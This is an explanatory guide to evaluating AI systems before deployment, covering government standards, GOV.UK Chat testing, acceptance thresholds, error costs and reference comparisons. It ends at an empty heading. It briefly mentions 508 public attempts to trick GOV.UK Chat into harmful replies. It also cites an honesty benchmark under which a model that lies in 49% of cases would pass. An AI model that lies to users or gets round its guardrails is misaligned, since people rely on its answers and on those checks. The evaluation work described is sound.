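# Performance evaluation of AI systems before sign-off: benchmark comparison, formal system testing and the risk mitigation plan

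## What is evaluated before an AI system is approved

Pre-deployment evaluation checks whether an AI system performs well enough to go into use and whether its remaining risks are acceptable. A hospital does this before it adopts software that reads scans, and an AI company does it before it releases a new model. Evaluators compare the system's results with a reference standard, which may be a set of agreed correct answers, the performance of human staff or another system. They also run formal tests on the complete system. A named person or body then weighs the evidence. Sign-off is their recorded decision to accept the remaining risk and allow deployment.

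Two government documents describe the process in enough detail to serve as guides. In July 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which advises the Australian Government on digital projects, released the *Australian Government AI technical standard*. Its 42 statements follow a system from design to decommissioning, and each has criteria marked "required" or "recommended". The standard is meant for agency executives, business owners, developers, testers, operations staff, suppliers and auditors. It applies whether an agency builds or buys a system, and an agency that adopts it must satisfy every required criterion. It does not cover incidental uses, such as a grammar checker inside office software. In June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) extended the standard to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. The *Agentic AI addendum* adds checks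 on how an AI agent uses its tools, environment and memory, and leaves the original statements in force.

The British counterpart is looser, and departments may adapt it as they see fit. Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025) is the framework of the Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of test specialists in UK departments. According to CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), the community drew it up after a workshop in March 2025 and published a trial version that June. Its intended readers include product managers, data scientists, test engineers, legal and ethics advisers, and the senior officials who approve projects.

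### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. In a chatbot, it is the large language model that writes the text. The system is the model and everything built around it.

GOV.UK Chat, for example, answers the public's questions using the British government's website. It went live in the GOV.UK app in May 2026, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026). *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes its parts. A filter selects current, authoritative pages and leaves out any that contain personal information. Search software finds the passages closest in meaning to the user's question and re-ranks them. A router separates greetings and requests for advice from questions that published guidance can answer. A model made by Anthropic writes the reply, under standing instructions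 (the system prompt) to rely only on GOV.UK guidance. One guardrail blocks inappropriate questions before the model replies, and another checks the reply.

A wrong answer can start in any of these places. If the search returns the wrong page, even an excellent model will probably answer wrongly. The surrounding parts can also catch what the model alone might let through. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 attempts over two public pilots to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response, all of which the guardrails stopped. This result applies to the system with its guardrails, so it is not evidence about the same model behind another agency's website with different guardrails or none.

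An agency approves the system under test, which is one exact version of the whole product, including its model, prompts, data sources, filters and interface. The model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems) is therefore not enough to decide whether the agency should deploy the product. The British engineers assessed GOV.UK Chat both component by component and from end to end, which is sensible because component tests help locate the faults that end-to-end tests expose.

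### Verification, validation and some unstable words

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it is fit for its intended use. The Digital Transformation Agency takes its definitions of both terms from international standards. Both definitions require "objective evidence" and differ only in what that evidence must confirm. Boban makes the same distinction and adds that fitness for use means fitness in real-world conditions.

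In May 2026, LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes, put common tax questions to the GOV.UK Chat chatbot. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that when asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the chatbot replied that none would. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may well be due. On its face, this is a failure of verification, because the chatbot's specification includes factual accuracy and completeness, judged against published guidance.

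In another of LITRG's questions, an imagined pensioner with a £33,000 pension asked whether to give back a winter heating payment. The chatbot first answered no, without qualification. Further down, it suggested checking whether income was over the threshold, which is £35,000 and applies to total income, and it linked to the correct guidance. An assessor who compared the full reply with the source page might pass it, but LITRG worried about people who read only the first line. Validation should test whether the answer works for those readers, because checking against the specification won't show this unless the specification includes it as a requirement.

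In machine learning, "validation" can also mean testing candidate models on a validation dataset so that developers can choose between them during development. A supplier who reports good "validation results" may mean only that the model did well on this dataset, which does not show that the product suits its users.

The meanings of "testing" and "evaluation" also vary. In Boban's framework, testing covers the whole system, including its infrastructure, interfaces and data flows, while evaluation covers the model. Under a second distinction in the same document, testing generates the evidence, evaluation interprets it, and assurance is the resulting confidence that the system is safe, fair and accountable. The two distinctions are inconsistent, because the results of a whole-system test also need interpreting. The Australian standard calls the stage that covers testing, verification and validation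 of the entire system "Evaluate", which is close to the opposite of the British usage. A buyer who hears that a product "has passed evaluation" should therefore find out what the supplier evaluated.

### Formal and informal testing

The Australian standard separates testing into formal and informal phases. The Digital Transformation Agency defines formal testing as the phase in which the system under test has a formal version and the outcomes decide whether it goes into production. Informal testing, which the standard defines only by implication, is what developers run for their own guidance while the system is still changing. The same test can belong to either phase, depending on whether the version is fixed and whether the result will be used to decide on deployment.

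Fixing the version matters because test results apply only to the version tested. If an engineer rewrites the system prompt halfway through testing, the results from before and after the change come from different systems. Better models and many rounds of revision raised GOV.UK Chat's accuracy score from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%, and the team made significant changes between the web pilot and the later app pilot. The Government Digital Service cites both pilots as grounds for opening up access. The web pilot had far more users than the app pilot (10,136 compared with 641), but it tested an earlier version.

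An agency that buys a system may have to install it and connect it to its own data before formal testing can begin, because the system it intends to use does not exist until then. A system that learns in operation changes its behaviour while its version number stays the same, and a supplier's automatic update can have much the same effect on a system that does not learn. Under the standard, agencies find out whether a product learns in use and whether they can switch off such learning or updating. Where learning continues, agencies have to rely partly on closer monitoring after deployment, because formal testing beforehand cannot cover later changes.

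### Why software testing habits do not carry over unchanged

Conventional software testing suits programs that follow explicit rules. Boban gives the example of a benefit open to people with an income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000. A tester writes a case that meets both conditions, cases that fail one or both, and a case at exactly £20,000. Each case has one right answer. If the program gets them all right, the tester can be nearly certain that it applies the rule correctly until somebody edits the rule.

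A language model does not fit this pattern, most obviously because the same input can produce different outputs. A single pass is therefore weak evidence, since the same question may fail on the next run. Testers have to repeat a case and set a threshold for the combined results. For systems that learn from data, Boban expects the conclusion to be a statistical claim that performance reaches a given level with a given degree of confidence.

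Testers also need a way to decide whether an answer is correct, which they call a test oracle. For the benefit rule, the oracle is the rule itself. A question such as how to apply for free childcare has many acceptable answers, worded too variously to list in advance. The Government Digital Service used subject experts and automated tools, including a second language model acting as judge. Expert time is scarce. In the web pilot, users asked 23,838 questions and the team scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand, about one in 22. An automated judge can cover more pairs but also makes mistakes, so its scores need checking too. Where no full specification exists, testers can instead compare the system with a baseline, meaning the measured performance of the process or version it would replace.

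Evaluation also covers the effects of small changes. Software teams use regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change, to find what the change has broken. A minor edit to ordinary software often has limited consequences, but the Digital Transformation Agency warns that a step change in an AI system's parameters can have significant ones, and it considers traditional regression testing insufficient. Even a change to the interface can affect the safety measures. The GOV.UK Chat team considered showing users the start of an answer while the model was still generating the rest, and found that it would first have to redesign some guardrails, probably because a check on the finished answer would come after users had started reading it.

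### The sequence from risk assessment to retest

Under Australian policy, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires most federal bodies, with exceptions for defence and intelligence, to begin an assessment at the design stage and finish it before deployment. They must put this requirement into effect by 15 December 2026. US federal agencies have their own requirements. The steps between design and deployment are much the same in the Australian and British documents, though the job titles differ.

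Evaluation begins with a risk assessment. In Australia, an assessing officer, who may be a technical specialist or a project officer from the business area, rates the inherent risks, which are the risks before any measures are taken against them. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool*, the assessment can end there if all the risks are low and an approving officer endorses it. If any risk is rated medium or high, a full assessment follows. The British equivalent is a risk register drawn up at the planning stage. The risk mitigation plan develops from this first list and records each risk, the measure taken against it, the measure's owner and the evidence that it works.

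The project team then sets acceptance criteria, which are conditions fixed before testing that the system must meet to be approved. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025), each criterion should state in verifiable terms when a potential harm is adequately controlled. A test plan sets out the methods, tools and metrics for checking whether the system meets the criteria.

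Data scientists usually make the comparison with the reference standard. For GOV.UK Chat, this included comparing its accuracy with that of widely used consumer assistants, which scored lower on questions about government. Test engineers run the system tests, and prospective users take part in acceptance testing or a pilot. The resulting test report gives the outcome of each test case, the causes of any failures, and advice on which repairs must be made before deployment and which can wait. In Boban's example scorecard for such a report, the system meets its 90% accuracy target, responds fast enough and runs for 24 hours without a crash, but it has two security vulnerabilities that comparing answers alone would have missed, including one in the interface that receives its input. The British report ends by recommending whether to proceed, proceed with conditions or rework the system.

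Next, the assessing officer returns to the risks and completes the summary table required by the Australian form. The table lists every risk first rated medium or high, the measures against it and their effect on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once those measures are in place. It can include measures that an agency has yet to apply, but the policy requires agencies to apply all agreed measures before they deploy the system. The form does not replace the fuller risk plan, so agencies have to keep the two consistent.

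Senior people are responsible for sign-off. In the British framework, the senior responsible owner or a governance board makes the decision, and the record may be a signed form or meeting minutes. In Australia, the approving officer approves the assessment, which is not quite the same as deciding to deploy. If the inherent risk is high, a board or senior executive must also govern the use, and the agency's accountable official must receive the reasons for the rating, the proposed mitigations and the residual risks. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Basic information* advises agencies to divide responsibilities among several officers where possible.

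Approval lasts only as long as the system and its use stay materially the same. In the British framework, operations staff monitor the live system, and a retrained or updated model goes through testing and governance sign-off again. Australian agencies must recheck the assessment after any material change in scope, usage or operation, and the relevant officer or body must approve any revision. High-risk uses also need a review at least every 12 months. Suppliers will make some material changes without the agency's knowledge, and the Digital Transformation Agency suggests that agencies use their contracts to obtain notice of them.

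## Setting the pass mark before testing

To set an acceptance criterion, the project team starts with a harm, works out which failure of the system would cause it, chooses a metric that detects the failure and sets a threshold for that metric. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, use the example of software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in images of moles. The gravest harm is an untreated cancer, which can result when the software classifies a malignant mole as benign, so the metric is the share of melanomas the software misses. A hospital might then require the software to miss no more than 5% of the melanomas in a stated set of images. Flagging benign moles causes needless examinations and worry, a different harm that needs its own criterion.

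Which failures matter depends on where the system will be used. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) gives the example of an aerospace parts manufacturer, which may have little reason to worry about hateful content but could face serious safety problems from incorrect technical outputs. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes Singapore's assurance pilot, in which each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it and chose some of them to test in the time available. Evidence about the untested risks still has to come from other sources.

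### Precision, recall and the two error rates

Suppose the hospital tests the software on 1,000 moles, of which 50 are melanomas.

| | Software flags the mole | Software does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Benign | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of melanomas the software flags (40 out of 50, or 80%). The false negative rate is the share it misses (10 out of 50, or 20%). The false positive rate is the share of benign moles it flags (95 out of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged moles that are melanomas (40 out of 135, or about 30%).

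Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 89.5% here. Software that never flagged anything would score 95% and find no cancers. Similarly, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no" could score about as well as a real app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%.

Precision also changes with the mix of cases. If only 5 moles in 1,000 were melanomas and both error rates stayed the same, the software would find 4 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 4%. A pass mark for precision therefore means little unless the criterion also states how common the condition is among the cases tested.

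### A decision threshold from the costs of error

Software of this kind usually gives each case a probability and flags the cases above a decision threshold. This threshold is a setting inside the system, separate from the pass mark, which applies to the test results. Lowering the threshold catches more melanomas but raises more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how serious each kind of error is.

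Let p be the probability that a case is positive, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is at least as cheap when

(1 − p)F ≤ pM, which rearranges to p ≥ F / (F + M).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is one half. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%.

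*From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) applies the rule to wearable devices that screen for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. A false alarm costs $690.15 for follow-up monitoring and a doctor's appointment. The cost of a miss is the cost of treating a stroke, $44,929, multiplied by the patient's chance of having one within a year. For patients with a 2.5% chance of stroke, a miss costs $1,123 and the threshold is 0.381. At 3.7%, a miss costs $1,662 and the threshold is 0.293, and at 5.5%, a miss costs $2,471 and the threshold is 0.218. If a patient in the 3.7% group has a 0.30 probability of atrial fibrillation, flagging has an expected cost of 0.70 × $690, or $483, and not flagging has an expected cost of 0.30 × $1,662, or $499. The device should therefore flag this patient, even though the patient probably does not have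 the condition.

The threshold rises above one half when false alarms are the worse error. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examines whether to offer each deceased-donor kidney in the usual sequence. In its main results, wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence counts twice as much as wrongly taking it out, which puts the threshold at 2/3.

All of this assumes the probabilities are right. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example in which a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, so the threshold for flagging a patient is 1/3. One group of patients has a true probability of 0.40, and flagging them contributes to a 17% cut in expected costs. An overconfident model estimates 0.23 for the same group, so it does not flag them and the whole reduction is lost.

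The costs need as much scrutiny as the probabilities. Bench sets the cost of a correct detection at zero to isolate the cost of errors. On Bench's own figures, however, confirming and treating a true case costs about $4,100 in the first year, more than any of the three estimates for a miss. If that sum were included, flagging a patient would never be the cheaper option, because the calculation counts only one year's medical bills and puts no value on avoiding disability or death. Bench calls the calculation a toy model and warns that a cost estimate presented without its assumptions can look more objective than it is. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that any ratio between the two errors assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial.

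A hospital that accepts some ratio can also use it to set a pass mark. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) derives the expected cost per case, which in the notation used here is

prevalence × false negative rate × M + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate × F.

If a missed melanoma counts as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the melanoma software's errors do an average harm of 0.05 × 0.20 × 20 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 1, or about 0.3 false alarms per mole. The figure is 1.0 for never flagging a mole and 0.95 for flagging every mole. The software therefore does much less harm than either alternative, even though it is less accurate than never flagging.

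### Four kinds of acceptance criterion

An absolute threshold is a fixed number. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, contrasts a demonstration, where a committee watches the tool handle one document correctly, with the requirements for real use. The tool should get at least 99% of elements right across every case and every repeat, and return identical output for identical input. At least 95% of the passages it cites should exist in the source. Its stated confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve (AUC) of at least 0.70. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Fixed numbers are easy to check, but somebody has to explain why 99% is enough. FINOS's *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance for financial firms, says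 that systems built on language models will probably have to pass with less than the 100% that firms often expect of ordinary software.

Many teams justify the pass mark by comparing the system with the process it would replace. The Digital Transformation Agency says that assessment criteria should address human error rates on similar work, among other matters. The British government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises teams to document business as usual before they introduce the AI, which is sensible because the old process may be impossible to measure afterwards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the team must still choose whether to compare the system with the average human or the best one. The pass mark also depends on the system's role. They argue that software which replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups should outperform dermatologists,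 while software that only adds to visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable at a lower level.

A system can pass a relative threshold and still perform badly if the present process is bad. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) treats "better than baseline" on its own as a gap in compliance with Article 9 of the EU AI Act. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) combines the two approaches for robustness tests by setting the pass mark at either a minimum for the field or the supplier's claimed performance less a stated tolerance, whichever is higher. With a minimum of 85%, a claim of 92% and a tolerance of three percentage points, the system must reach 89%. If the supplier claimed only 86%, the system would still have to reach 85%. An agency could use the same rule with the measured performance of its present process in place of the supplier's claim.

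Minimum levels for each affected group keep a good average from hiding a bad result in one group. The 80% recall in the table could mean that the system detected 36 of 40 melanomas (90%) in one group of patients and 4 of 10 (40%) in another. Some teams limit the gap between groups instead. A developer can meet this limit by making the system worse for the group it serves best, so a gap limit works better alongside a minimum than in place of one.

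Rare, severe failures need their own limit because an average gives them no more weight than trivial ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This limit is less strict than it may sound, because if each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of working, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The limit should also reflect what the system can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends release criteria for AI agents that vary with their autonomy, the scope of their capabilities and the sensitivity of the field. For example, an agent that can make payments should face a tighter limit than one that drafts letters.

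### Fixing the criteria and separating the testers

People who have already seen the results can usually find a pass mark that the system meets, or a way of analysing the results that lets it pass. For example, a system that answers a question correctly on four runs out of five passes if they count the best run but fails if they require every run to be right. The test plan should therefore fix the metrics, thresholds, test data, number of runs and rules for excluding cases before formal testing begins. FINOS also wants all relevant stakeholders to agree the criteria by then.

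Criterion 79 of the Australian standard requires agencies to set assessment criteria for the model at the training stage, well before formal testing, against metrics they have already defined for the system. The criteria should cover the tolerance for errors and negative impacts, as well as model quality, security, privacy and ethics. The standard also recommends that agencies reconsider their metrics as a project progresses. They can do so and still test against fixed metrics if they make any changes before formal testing. A team that changes a pass mark after seeing the results should record the reason and test again on fresh data.

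To reduce bias in testing, Criterion 91 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* requires agencies to keep formal test data separate from development data. Otherwise, developers may tune the system to the test cases, which would inflate its score. In its notes on the criterion, the agency suggests designing test cases from the requirements before building the system, and choosing test subjects who took no part in development.

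The notes also call for "a degree of independence" between testers and developers. Developers have deadlines and a stake in the result, and if they have misread a requirement, their tests are likely to repeat the mistake. The phrase could cover two colleagues in the same team, which seems too little independence for a high-risk system. InfoGovANZ's *AI Testing Plan Template* (2025) assigns independent validation to internal audit when the risk is elevated. It also lets records, risk or technology staff test the system if an organisation has no data scientists, with outside experts if necessary.

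### RISED, a worked set of thresholds

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a five-dimension framework and a complete set of default pass marks for software that supports clinical decisions. It cites a widely used American model for predicting sepsis that passed internal benchmarks but missed 67% of cases in an outside study of 38,455 hospital stays, while raising alerts for 18% of all stays.

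| Dimension | Main metric | Default pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Average share of decisions that flip after small changes to how a patient's data appear | Under 5% |
| Inclusivity | Gap in AUC between the patient groups with the best and worst results | At most 0.05 |
| Sensitivity | Largest share of decisions that flip when the decision threshold moves from 0.50 to anywhere between 0.10 and 0.90 | At most 10% |
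| Equity | Correlation between the model's scores and a separate measure of need | At least 0.70 |
| Deployability | Time to process the whole test group | At most 500 milliseconds |

For metrics with sampling error, the verdict depends on the 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the test data. The model passes if the whole interval is on the right side of the pass mark and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. If the interval contains the pass mark, the verdict is "inconclusive" and the team needs a larger test. A statistical correction accounts for the number of criteria tested at once.

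An equity result never blocks approval, because it depends too heavily on how the evaluators measure need. In one group of hospital patients, the correlation was 0.15 when they measured need by the outcome itself and 0.76 when they measured it by the number of inpatient stays, which was already an input to the model.

The researchers trained the same type of model on one simulated and six real patient datasets, and tested each model on the 20% of the data they had held back.

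| Data (number of records) | AUC | Reliability | Inclusivity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients (10,000) | 0.96 | 6.4%, fail | 0.059, inconclusive | 19.9%, fail |
| Heart disease, 1989 (303) | 0.87 | 7.8%, inconclusive | 0.118, inconclusive | 34.4%, fail |
| Readmission with diabetes, 1999–2008 (99,492) | 0.64 | 0.04%, pass | 0.262, fail | 49.1%, fail |
| Heart disease survey, 2024 (9,747) | 0.84 | 1.1%, pass | 0.328, fail | 22.5%, fail |
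| Diabetes survey, 2023 (27,114) | 0.84 | 1.7%, pass | 0.183, fail | 32.5%, fail |
| Diabetes survey with laboratory tests, 2021–2023 (4,096) | 0.96 | 2.7%, pass | 0.075, inconclusive | 9.8%, inconclusive |
| Heart disease telephone survey, 2024 (44,888) | 0.77 | 3.6%, pass | 0.233, fail | 64.2%, fail |

Every model met the time limit, but none passed Inclusivity or Sensitivity. On the simulated data, a model failed both despite an AUC of 0.96, which shows that a single high score can hide failures on other measures. The best result on real data was due in large part to a blood sugar input, which a working system might not have before diagnosis. These research models were trained for the study, so the table is not evidence about products that hospitals use.

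The evidence for the Inclusivity failures seems strong where the samples are large. In the 2024 heart disease survey, two groups had fewer than 30 people in the test data, too few to count under the framework's rules. Leaving them out reduces the gap from 0.328 to 0.221, which is still a clear failure.

The Sensitivity failures are harder to interpret because a model can fail without being unstable in any ordinary sense. If an illness is hard to predict, a well-calibrated model will give many patients a probability between 0.10 and 0.50, and all of them change category when the decision threshold drops from 0.50 to 0.10. With the simulated patients, moving the threshold by five points changed only about 2% of decisions. A hospital that has fixed its decision threshold in advance would learn more from a narrower range around it. The RISED software also reports results for thresholds from 0.30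 to 0.70.

### Arbitrary and convenient thresholds

Critics can fairly call such pass marks arbitrary. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that their defaults are starting values drawn from published conventions, and that users should recalibrate them. On the simulated data, the same model fails Reliability if the pass mark is 5% and passes if it is 7.5%. The result also depends on how testers change the data. Rescaling patients' ages flipped as few as 2.5% of decisions, while adding random noise flipped up to 10.1%.

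One reply is to try a range of pass marks. The same model fails Sensitivity at every mark from 5% to 15%, so the exact choice within that range does not change the verdict. The Reliability verdict does change within the range that reasonable people would defend. In such cases, the approver should see the measured result and the reasons for the pass mark as well as the "fail" verdict.

Another reply, in *Governance-as-Code*, is that a written justification leaves the subjectivity in place but makes it "auditable". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues likewise think uniform thresholds cannot work across so many uses, and want developers to document the value judgements behind their choices. This seems right, but documentation helps only if someone with the authority to reject a poor reason reads it.

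The suspicion that developers choose thresholds they know they can pass is harder to answer. The developer that limits answers to restricted questions also requires its model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. It published this figure in advance, yet a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. Fixing a threshold early therefore does not help much if the developer already knows roughly how its models score. It is better to derive the number from the harm, or from a minimum that the developer does not control, and to have the people who will answer for the harm set it. Even a lenient number improves on vague wording, because a test can show that the system missed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises a commitment that a developer "may" shut a system down "if we determine" that the risk is too great, and no test result could show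 that the developer had broken that commitment.

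## Comparing the system with a reference standard

A test score means little without a comparison. A system that settles 70% of insurance claims correctly may be much better or much worse than the present staff. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) reports that many practitioners are unsure how benchmark results relate to their own applications. The choice of reference matters because each kind shows something different about the system.

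### Six kinds of reference

Expert-agreed answers suit questions that have a right answer. Several experts label each case, preferably without seeing one another's labels, and then settle their disagreements. The comparison measures how often the system gives the agreed answer, but not how much the experts disagreed before settling on it. If three radiologists split two to one over a scan, the final label looks as certain as any other, and a system that matches the dissenting radiologist gets no credit. Evaluators can keep this information by reporting the experts' rate of agreement and scoring disputed cases separately.

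Comparing the system with people on the same cases shows whether it does better than they do, but the test conditions have to be fair to both. A radiologist normally sees the patient's history and earlier scans, so a test that supplies a single image underestimates the radiologist's performance. A test without time pressure may overestimate how well the same radiologist works at the end of a night shift. People and the system can also make different errors at the same rate. A nurse and a triage system might each miss 5 urgent cases in 100, but the nurse's misses could all be borderline while the system's include a patient with obvious chest pain.

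The current process is a broader reference because it includes the forms, software and second checks around the staff. Comparing whole processes shows what deployment would change, but it may not show which part is responsible for the change. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a personnel agent that replaced a mixture of human work and software, which made an isolated technical comparison difficult. The teams interviewed for the paper commonly measured productivity by the time taken to complete a task. That measure favours a fast system unless it also counts the time people spend correcting the output.

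An earlier version of the same system is usually the easiest reference to arrange, because the questions and scoring rules already exist. However, total scores can hide new errors. Suppose the old version answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 920. The new version may have corrected 60 errors and introduced 40, so evaluators need a list of the questions whose results changed. If a team compares each release only with the previous one and tolerates a loss of one percentage point each time, accuracy can fall by five points over five releases without a failed comparison. Comparing every release with the original baseline as well prevents this.

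A buyer can compare a system with its competitors to see what else is available. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) compares models on 161 tasks about scientific images, with three attempts at each. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first, with all three attempts right on 103 tasks (64%), two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Cost per task varied almost a hundredfold across all the models. Gemini led in only three of the eight scientific domains, so a laboratory in one of the other five might do better with another model. A ranking also doesn't establish whether any of the systems is good enough, and even Gemini got at least one attempt wrong on 58 tasks.

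Public benchmarks let an agency use results that somebody else has paid for, but it can be hard to tell exactly what a published score refers to. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 100,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of groups. Such differences are hard to explain because 96.5% of the model and metric combinations lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Benchmark names can also mislead, as when Reuel and colleagues traced the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" to one organisation's run of MATH-500, a smaller set of problems.

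### How often deployers compare at all

Many organisations deploy AI agents without systematically comparing them with a baseline. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, and focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Only 39% of respondents compared their agent with a non-agentic baseline, such as existing software or human staff, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

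Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 used no benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions. These methods usually compare systems only after people have begun to depend on them, so they cannot support a first sign-off unless the agency confines them to a limited pilot. The other five made their own benchmarks. One wrote its test set from scratch with expert labels, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

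The reasons are mostly practical. Regulated fields have little public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A supplier that adapts its agent to every client cannot easily reuse one client's test for the next. Some results also arrive late, since mistakes in insurance paperwork prepared by an agent may show up only when a claim fails or a patient's approval is delayed. Human review fills much of the gap, and 74% of respondents to the question on evaluation methods used it.

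The sample draws disproportionately on the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. It also consists only of deployed systems. Among practitioners who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent, but teams that found their old software better would probably have had no deployed agent to report. The survey is therefore good evidence that agents reach users without formal comparison, but it is poor evidence that skipping the comparison does no harm.

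### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Human drivers are difficult to use as a reference for a driverless car, because serious crashes are rare and researchers cannot stage them with volunteers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, instead uses a computer model of a driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The modelled driver is sober, alert and always watching the danger, so it is a stricter reference than the average motorist.

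Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain the method in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. Engineers collect situations in which another road user creates the danger, such as a car turning across the taxi's path. These situations come from records of human crashes, Waymo's test driving and expert knowledge of the area the taxis will serve. The engineers then simulate how Waymo's software and the model driver would respond. The model starts to react to the other road user's unexpected action after a delay based on how long attentive people take to respond. Waymo compares their collisions and risk of serious injury, and uses the model's results as the acceptance criterion. This is one of several tests Waymo applies before a release.

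Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) published numbers for a related comparison in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions*. They reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put each simulated driver in the place of the person who had to respond to the danger.

| | Collisions avoided | Reduction in serious injury risk |
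|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver model | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's software | 75% | 93% |

The differences are larger when measured by the harm that remains. For every 100 of the original crashes, the model driver would still have had 37.5 and Waymo's software 25, a third fewer. The remaining injury risk was 16% for the model and 7% for the software, less than half the model's.

These results are good evidence of how well the software responds to danger that someone else creates. They do not cover dangers that the software creates itself, for instance by stopping where no human would. The crashes also come from human driving, and an automated system may get into kinds of trouble that seldom appear in human crash records. Waymo built the software, the simulation and the reference driver. An outside evaluator would therefore want to check the reference driver's reaction times in particular, since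 a slightly slower reference driver would make the software look better.

### A diagnostic trial with fixed goals

*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that used expert-agreed answers and fixed goals to evaluate IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease. It is an older example, but its design is unusually clear. IDx-DR decides from photographs of the retina whether a patient has more than mild disease, and no doctor reads the images first.

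The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where ordinary clinic staff took the photographs. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin supplied the reference diagnosis. Its graders had better evidence than the software received, including wide-field photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina. The researchers had set goals for sensitivity (also called recall) and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears.

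| | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both results exceeded their goals, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the software in 2018. But the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so that result would have been inconclusive under the RISED framework's stricter rule for intervals. A test plan therefore has to state whether the goal applies to the measured result or to the lower end of its interval.

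The reference standard was hard to match because the graders could see signs that an ordinary photograph might miss. A high score against it shows that the software loses little by working from simpler images. To know whether patients would fare better than under the present process, we would also need to know how many of them would otherwise have had an eye examination and how well the examiners would have done. The software gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whom the reading centre could grade. The accuracy figures exclude the rest, and a clinic needs a plan for them.

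### A benchmark run, step by step

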